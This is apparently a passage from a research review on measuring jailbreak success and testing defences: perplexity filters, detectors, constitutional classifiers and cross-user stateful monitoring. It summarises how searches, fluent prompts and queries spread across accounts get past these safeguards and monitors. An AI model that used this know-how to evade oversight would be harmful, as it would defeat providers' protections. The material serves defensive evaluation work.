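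Using a different judge for the final count removes errors that only the first judge makes, but judges share many errors. The audit collected responses that every judge but one had misclassified and tested the remaining judge on them. Three judges with overall accuracies of 51 to 59% classified only 17 to 30% of these responses correctly. For some requests, nearly all the judges agreed on the wrong label, so agreement between judges cannot replace human labels.

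### Judges that agree well with people

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026) reports more favourable results. Mu tested six published judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. Five of the judges need a general language model, and Mu used the same one for all five so that differences between them would come from their methods.

The most accurate judge was JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions, finds the parts of the response that address each one, and adds up the scores. It agreed with people on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, and it counted only 5.8% and 3.9% of the failures as successes. The StrongREJECT rubric came second, with 89.5% and 93.0% agreement, followed by HarmBench's classifier. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, did noticeably worse.

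High accuracy can be misleading on the second set, because only 73 of its 330 responses were successes. A judge that rejected everything would be right 78% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge was right 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the responses it counted as successes were failures.

JADES's developers created the first set, so its labels may reflect their own idea of success. JailMeter's developers created the second, and JADES beat JailMeter, another of the six judges, on that set as well. This makes it less likely that JADES did well only because the labels suited it.

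The second set contains no refusals, so easy refusals cannot explain its high accuracies. Other differences from the coin flip audit probably matter more. The responses in this set all came from GPT-4o mini, whereas the audit used open models, some of them very small, and attacks that can produce garbled text. The audit also kept only harmless responses that a judge had labelled harmful, and it tested older classifiers instead of the rubric. The two results are compatible, because a structured judge can be accurate on coherent responses from a capable model while several common classifiers fail on cases that another judge has already misclassified.

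Scores also depend on the model that applies the rubric. When Davis and colleagues used the StrongREJECT rubric with three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, the scores were off by about 0.30 on refusals, which should score zero. Mu's shared model had 27 billion parameters and was an uncensored version, so that it would not refuse to grade harmful text.

### What a sound protocol reports

A success rate needs a definition of success. Nguyen and colleagues point out that instructions for a harmful activity may have to be correct to be useful, whereas a harassing message can do harm simply by existing. The requests also need checking, because an answer to a harmless request is not a jailbreak, however accurately the judge grades it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examined ten requests about political activities from a published benchmark. Answering would clearly have broken OpenAI's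 policy for only one of them; seven were borderline and two were harmless.

Researchers should also report how many tries each request gets and whether the rate counts responses or requests. When Nguyen and colleagues gave DeepInception one try on Vicuna and a rewriting attack up to 25, the rewriting attack led by 64% to 32%. DeepInception led by 66% to 16% when both had at most five tries. The rewriting attack also had one starting point instead of five in the second comparison, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal.

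A fair comparison gives plain requests as many tries as the attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with a setting that makes responses more random, and got at least one apparent success on 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study reached 88% with about 50 tries, under a similar but not identical judge. Much of that jailbreak's success might therefore have been possible without it.

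To make a judge's verdicts interpretable, a paper should give the judge's name, version, instructions and threshold, along with its error rates on human-labelled responses from the same attack and target model. The labelled sample should include rejected responses, which the coin flip audit lacked, and the labellers should not know which attack produced each response. The sample can be fairly small. If people confirm 160 of 200 randomly chosen accepted responses, the estimated precision is 80%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points.

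The final judge should be separate from the one that guided the search, and both need checking. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, used one judge to build its test cases and another to evaluate the results. People checked samples of both judges' decisions and agreed with 94% and 98% of them. In every disagreement, the judge had recorded a success when the attack did not have its intended effect.

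A paper can also give the number of accepted responses for each request. Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping all prompts, responses and scores, including those from failed attempts. Other researchers could then grade the same responses with a better judge without running the attack again.

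## Filters, classifiers and query monitoring tested against search

Researchers use judges to score attacks after an experiment, but a provider can run a similar classifier on live traffic and block whatever it flags. If the classifier misses an attack, someone may get harmful help. It can also block users who asked for nothing harmful.

Because attacks are rare, even a low false alarm rate can mean that most blocked queries are harmless. Suppose a service receives a million queries a day, of which 100 are attacks. A filter that catches 90% of attacks and blocks 1% of harmless queries would stop 90 attacks and about 10,000 harmless queries. Fewer than one in 100 blocked queries would be an attack. A defence's success rate against attacks is therefore hard to judge without its false alarm rate, which many tests leave out.

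### Filters that check the wording

A perplexity filter uses a small language model to measure each prompt's perplexity (how poorly the model predicts the text) and flags prompts above a threshold. *Breaking the Assumptions* cites a measurement in which nearly 90% of GCG's strings had a perplexity above 1,000, so a filter catches most of them easily. Some filters score a short window of tokens at a time, because averaging over a long fluent prompt can hide a little gibberish. If 180 tokens have a perplexity of 20 and another 20 tokens have a perplexity of 5,000, the whole prompt scores only about 35.

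Harmless text can also have high perplexity, for example if it contains code, a table of figures or many spelling mistakes. In an early perplexity filter, a threshold alone raised too many false alarms, so the developers added a second classifier that considered both perplexity and prompt length.

*Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit from August 2026, tested a perplexity filter on fluent jailbreaks. The researchers collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources and tried them on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They checked these 600 conversations at five thresholds, for a total of 3,000 records. The perplexity detector never fired, although 346 of the records were successful jailbreaks. (A separate rule based on token ratios filtered another 803 records, but not because of their perplexity.)

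Each conversation counts five times, so the 346 records amount to about 69 successes in 600 conversations. Two of the six models account for around nine in ten of the successes. This doesn't weaken the main finding, since the filter missed every success on every model.

The researchers conclude that no threshold would have worked, because the attacks had a lower perplexity than the average harmless prompt. A threshold low enough to catch them would block most ordinary traffic. That follows if the perplexities are right, but the audit did not measure how many harmless prompts each threshold would block. It also tested only fluent prompts, so it could not confirm that the detector caught gibberish.

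The audit also covered four defences that change the prompt before the model answers. SmoothLLM makes several copies with random character changes and takes a majority vote over the responses. Erase-and-Check deletes text from the end of the prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. Of the other two, one masks random words and restores them, and the other paraphrases the prompt. All four work best when a small change to the wording breaks the attack.

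| Defence | Average success rate over six models |
|---|---|
| None | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | 13.2% |
| Masking and restoring words | 10.7% |
| Paraphrasing | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 11.5% |

None of the defences made much difference on average, because a fluent jailbreak depends on its meaning, which survives small changes to the wording. In 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence, jailbreaks succeeded more often with the defence than without it. The largest rise in success rate was from 24% to 38%, with SmoothLLM on Microsoft's Phi-4.

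The researchers take this as evidence that a defence can make a model less safe. However, success on Google's Gemma 4 rose from 0% to 5% with the perplexity filter, and a filter that only blocks prompts cannot cause a jailbreak, so the results must vary by several points from run to run. The SmoothLLM rise has a p-value of about 0.03, but among 30 combinations, one p-value that low could easily occur by chance.

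The prompts in this audit came from public sources, not from a search. Prompts from a search that started with fluent text would probably pass the filter just as easily. The paper groups the genetic AutoDAN with GCG as an attack whose strings look statistically unusual, but AutoDAN's fluent prompts passed a perplexity filter in its developers' tests. Adding perplexity as a stealthiness goal would therefore help little against such a filter, since the goal cannot separate stealthy candidates from the rest if every candidate already passes.

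### Whether success and stealthiness conflict

A Pareto search is useful only if its goals conflict to some extent. If the most successful prompt were also the stealthiest, a search for success alone would find it. *OpenRT* (January 2026) seems to provide evidence on this. It measured both the success of published attacks on GPT-5.2 and the perplexity of their prompts, and concluded that the two do not correlate.

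The paper supports this with two examples and gives no correlation coefficient. The Mousetrap attack succeeded 97.5% of the time with a perplexity of 17, while SeqAR succeeded 25% of the time with a perplexity of 4.2. SeqAR was more fluent but less successful, as one would expect if the goals conflicted. The paper reports perplexities for 11 attacks in its text and their success rates in its results table.

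| Attack | Perplexity of prompts | Success on GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| SeqAR | 4.2 | 25.0% |
| In-context examples | 5.2 | 14.0% |
| CodeAttack | 5.4 | 22.0% |
| DrAttack | 7.1 | 32.0% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11.9 | 0.5% |
| GPTFuzzer | 14.4 | 11.0% |
| X-Teaming | 14.9 | 75.5% |
| Mousetrap | 17.0 | 97.5% |
| Crescendo | 22.5 | 32.5% |
| PAIR | 23.6 | 38.5% |
| FlipAttack | 412.2 | 13.5% |

The rank correlation between these two columns is 0.28, or 0.58 without FlipAttack. A positive correlation means that less fluent attacks tended to succeed more. With so few attacks, neither value is statistically significant, so the data are compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong conflict between fluency and success.

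Even a correlation of zero would not show whether the goals conflict within one search, because each row is a different method, whereas a search compares candidates that the same method produced. Suppose method X succeeds 20% of the time with prompts at a perplexity of 10 and 40% of the time at 30, while method Y succeeds 70% of the time at 10 and 90% at 30. With either method, making prompts more fluent by reducing perplexity from 30 to 10 lowers the success rate by 20 points. But if a benchmark happens to test X at 30 and Y at 10, the more fluent prompts will succeed more often, 70% of the time against 40%, because Y is the better method.

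A direct test of whether readability conflicts with success would run the same search several times with different perplexity limits and the same number of queries, then compare the success rates. The closest evidence comes from earlier attempts to make gradient attacks produce readable prompts, which failed with GCG but worked with a method that wrote prompts from left to right. How strongly the two goals conflict therefore seems to depend on how a search produces its candidates.

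Whether a perplexity filter catches an attack also depends on the filter's threshold. *OpenRT* calls a prompt stealthy if its perplexity is below 10 and not very stealthy if it is above 30. A filter set at 1,000, which was close to the best threshold for catching GCG, would probably let all 11 attacks through, though that threshold and *OpenRT*'s perplexity figures come from different language models.

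### Detectors and training that learn from known attacks

A learned detector is a classifier trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. It can recognise a fluent attack that a perplexity filter would miss, but only if the attack resembles something in its training data. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences in October 2025, four of which were learned detectors. The others relied on extra instructions to the model, safety training, or a check whose details the attacker was not supposed to know.

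They chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. Some attacks were genetic searches, and others used reinforcement learning, which trains the attacking model on its own successes and failures.

| Defence | Type | Attack goal | Method | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Instructions | Prompt injection | Genetic search | Above 95% |
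| RPO | Instructions | Jailbreak | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | Jailbreak | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Prompt injection | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Prompt injection | Genetic search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detector | Prompt injection | Genetic search | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | Prompt injection | Genetic search | 71% |
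| MELON | Hidden check | Prompt injection | Genetic search | 76% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Prompt injection | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed every time |

Ten of the 12 defences were tested against prompt injections, in which an outsider works against the user. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were tested against jailbreaks, but the rates listed for both come from reinforcement learning, so the results for genetic search all concern prompt injection. These results probably apply to jailbreaks to some extent, since a jailbreak search also has to find text that gets past a detector and makes the model comply. But a jailbreak has to get a response that the model's training discourages in any circumstances, whereas an injection may only have to trigger an ordinary action, such as sending an email, that the model would otherwise have no reason to refuse.

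Against the four detectors, the search received the detector's confidence score and decision for every candidate. It could therefore favour prompts that the detector missed, as a stealthiness goal should, whereas BlackDAN's search had no way to do this. An attacker may not get such detailed feedback from a commercial service. Nasr and colleagues chose generous conditions, including a large computing budget, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how many resources it would take. The 90% and 71% are therefore not estimates of how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

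Keeping a defence secret did not help much. The search reached a 76% success rate against MELON without knowing how its hidden check worked, and 95% with full knowledge of the method.

Known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two instruction-based defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign, but the search succeeded more than 95% of the time against all three. Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand to rule out any that merely exploited a weakness in the scoring, so judge errors are unlikely to explain the difference.

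Safety training on a fixed set of attacks has the same problem as training a detector on a fixed set. Nasr and colleagues compare it with earlier work on image classifiers, where training gave meaningful protection only if researchers kept generating new attacks against the current version of the model. Even then, it protected only against the kinds of attack used in training. Rainbow Teaming's retrained model fits this pattern, as it did much worse against a new search than against old prompts.

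People still did better than the automated search. More than 500 took part in an online competition, and on a subset of defences and tasks they collectively succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 69% for the search. A task counted as solved if any participant managed it, so the comparison doesn't show that a typical participant would beat the search. It does show that a defence can survive a strong search and still have weaknesses that people can find.

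Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary text. Nasr and colleagues write that stricter detectors could not have flagged them without many more false alarms, and that the detectors already raised more false alarms than the other defences. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks, and each extra detector can add false alarms. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they are easy to add and block some unsophisticated attacks.

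### Classifiers that read the response as well

A classifier that reads the model's response can catch harmful content even if the prompt looked innocent. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules, check both prompts and responses. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

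The false alarms behind the 0.38-point increase fall unevenly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam benchmark, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. A research chemist could therefore lose about one answer in four. The average increase is still small because most users never ask such questions.

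Larger classifiers raised fewer false alarms on both sets of questions while stopping the same share of attacks. This suggests that the smaller ones had trouble telling advanced chemistry from dangerous chemistry, and that the problem should shrink as classifiers improve. Providers can also choose to block less. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on one of its most capable models by about 85% to reduce false alarms. The model still blocked work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology, so researchers in those fields still faced many of the false alarms.

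Anthropic's next version has two stages. A probe that uses little compute reads the model's internal activations to screen all traffic, and a more powerful classifier, which uses more compute, examines only what the probe flags. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal. For example, if the probe flagged 5% of harmless exchanges and the second stage rejected 1% of those, users would see refusals on only 0.05%, and the classifier would run on only about one exchange in 20. The drawback is that an attack has to fool only one of the two stages.

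The second stage reads the prompt and the response together, whereas the first version of the system checked them separately. A response can seem harmless until one knows what the user asked. Human testers attacking a classifier that read both succeeded less than half as often as before, though this classifier on its own needed 50% more computing power. The two-stage design reduced the extra computing power for the whole system to about 1%.

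In a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Human testers made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability but no jailbreak that worked across many requests. These results are much better than those of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues broke. However, 198,000 human attempts are a different test from the same number of queries in an automated search, which can use each result to choose the next query.

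In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that automated search can defeat deployed classifiers of this kind, but that it needs hundreds of thousands of queries and triggers many flags. UK AISI therefore recommends batch-level monitoring.

### Monitoring across turns and queries

Batch-level monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions. A single blocked query is weak evidence, since harmless users also trigger filters, but thousands of similar blocked queries are hard to explain as harmless use. A provider can investigate such a pattern without refusing anyone's query in the meantime. The time this takes matters more when a search needs only a few dozen queries, as many of REPRO's runs did, than when it needs hundreds of thousands.

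A narrower approach is to monitor one conversation over several turns, because each message may seem harmless by itself. *Breaking the Assumptions* tested a monitor that adds up evidence after every turn and raises an alarm once the total passes a threshold. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak, and the monitor flagged 306 of those, or 12.1%. It flagged 15.1% of the other conversations.

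The paper calls the latter false positives, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary users would be wrongly flagged. All 6,000 conversations appear to have been attacks, so most of these false positives were probably failed attacks, which a provider might well want to know about. The audit also used its own rule for combining the evidence, because the original method did not specify one, and half of its results came from a scorer that only looked for keywords. A more capable scorer might do much better, and the original developers had reported catching 93% of attacks on their own benchmark.

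A stateful classifier goes further and judges a query together with earlier related queries, which may come from other users. An ordinary, stateless classifier makes its decision C(xₜ) from the current query xₜ alone. A stateful one also uses a record of earlier queries, the state S, and updates it each time:

decision = C(xₜ, Sₜ₋₁), then Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where U is the rule for updating the state. The record covers all users because an attacker can spread queries over many accounts.

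In November 2026, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues tested a classifier of this type in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*. It turns each query into an embedding and compares it with the average embedding of each cluster. The query joins the most similar cluster if the similarity is at least 0.6, and otherwise starts a new one. Once a cluster has five members, a second language model uses a sample of them to assess whether the group as a whole looks like an attack. If so, the system blocks every later query that joins that cluster. A separate classifier still checks each query individually.

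Comparing a query with cluster averages is much faster than comparing it with every earlier query. If a million past queries formed 2,000 clusters, each new query would need 2,000 comparisons instead of a million. Sabolić and colleagues adapted their design from Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), who found in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that the original design added negligible delay for about 99% of traffic. Only the few queries that needed the second model took noticeably longer.

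This defence is well suited to countering evolutionary search because the search has to send many similar queries. Child prompts resemble their parents, so they tend to fall into the same clusters. Once the system blocks those clusters, every new candidate gets the same result, which leaves the search no basis for ranking them.

Sabolić and colleagues ran two searches on 35 harmful requests from HarmBench. One was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an evolutionary search that learns only whether the classifier blocked each query. The other was a version of PAIR limited to the same feedback.

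| Search | Maximum queries per request | Success, stateless classifier | Success, stateful classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 250,000 | 77% | 0% |
| PAIR | 9,600 | 80% | 9% |

With 35 requests, these rates mean that successes fell from 27 to none and from 28 to three. Even with no successes in 35, the true rate could be as high as about 8%, but the improvement is far too large to be chance. The classifier usually recognised the first attack after very few queries, and flagged its clusters early on every request.

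An attack counted as a success if the classifiers let the harmful request through. No target model answered the requests, so the experiment measures whether attacks evade the classifiers, not whether they obtain harmful help. A target model might still have refused some of the requests that got through. The results also do not depend on a judge's reading of responses, since there were none to judge.

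Attacks that Sabolić and colleagues adapted to this kind of defence still got through, with success rates of up to 100%.

### What monitoring across users costs

The stateful system blocked 3.5% of harmless queries, compared with 0.35% for the stateless classifier. One reason is that when the stateful system wrongly labels a cluster of queries harmful, it also blocks later users who ask about the same subject, whereas a stateless classifier's mistake on one query does not change how it treats the next.

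The difference in false alarms also makes the two success rates harder to compare. If Sabolić and colleagues had made a stateless classifier strict enough to block 3.5% of harmless queries, it would probably have stopped more attacks too. Some of the improvement may therefore come from blocking more queries overall, and the experiment cannot show how much.

Brown and colleagues compared the two kinds of classifier at similar false alarm rates. They studied cyberattacks in which the attacker splits a task among several accounts so each conversation looks harmless. They hid these attacks in harmless traffic and counted an attack as caught if the system refused any of its harmful requests.

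| Harmless traffic | Classifier | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the attack traffic | Stateless | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 times | Stateless | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The stateful classifier helped by about ten points at the same false alarm rate, compared with the 70 or more that Sabolić and colleagues found. The attacks were different, so the smaller gain may not apply to jailbreak searches. An attack split into separate tasks leaves fewer similar queries than a search that sends thousands of variants of one prompt.

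Both classifiers caught fewer attacks when there were 100 harmless conversations for every attack, though they could catch more by blocking more conversations. At that ratio, the stateful classifier caught 85% of attacks while blocking 4.3% of harmless conversations, and the stateless one had to block 9% to catch as many. A large provider's ratio is probably far higher, and Brown and colleagues expect the stateful classifier's advantage to narrow as the ratio grows. The runs behind the success rates of 0% and 9% contained no harmless traffic, so attacks may succeed more often on a busy service.

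Both stateful systems flagged a much larger share of harmless queries than the 0.05% that Anthropic's classifiers refused. The comparison is rough because the traffic differed and both systems used general language models with written instructions instead of classifiers trained for the task. Sabolić and colleagues took their harmless queries from public chat collections, which may not resemble a provider's real traffic. Better classifiers would probably reduce the false alarms considerably.

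Six testers attacked successive versions of Brown and colleagues' system for two months, using more than 1,000 user accounts. They found that ambiguous queries could stay in a cluster's memory and cause false alarms for a long time. The team then removed duplicates and showed the second model only the most suspicious examples. The testers also found that the system caught ordinary jailbreaks, which the team had not designed it to catch, because people reused variants of the same attack across accounts.

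A provider could further reduce the harm from false alarms by inspecting a suspicious cluster more closely instead of refusing it immediately, as Anthropic does with its first stage. Sabolić and colleagues assumed that the defender saw only the text of the queries, but a provider usually also knows which account sent each one and often how its owner paid. This information could help distinguish one person who sends 500 variants of a request from 500 people curious about the same subject.

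Monitoring across users requires a provider that receives all the queries. *Breaking the Assumptions* notes that people who run open-weight models on their own computers lack the moderation and abuse detection of commercial services. An attacker can search against such a model for as long as the hardware allows, and nobody else receives the queries. Protection for these models depends mostly on safety training, which varied widely in the same audit. Without any added defence, four of the six models refused all 100 single-message attacks, while one complied with 56.
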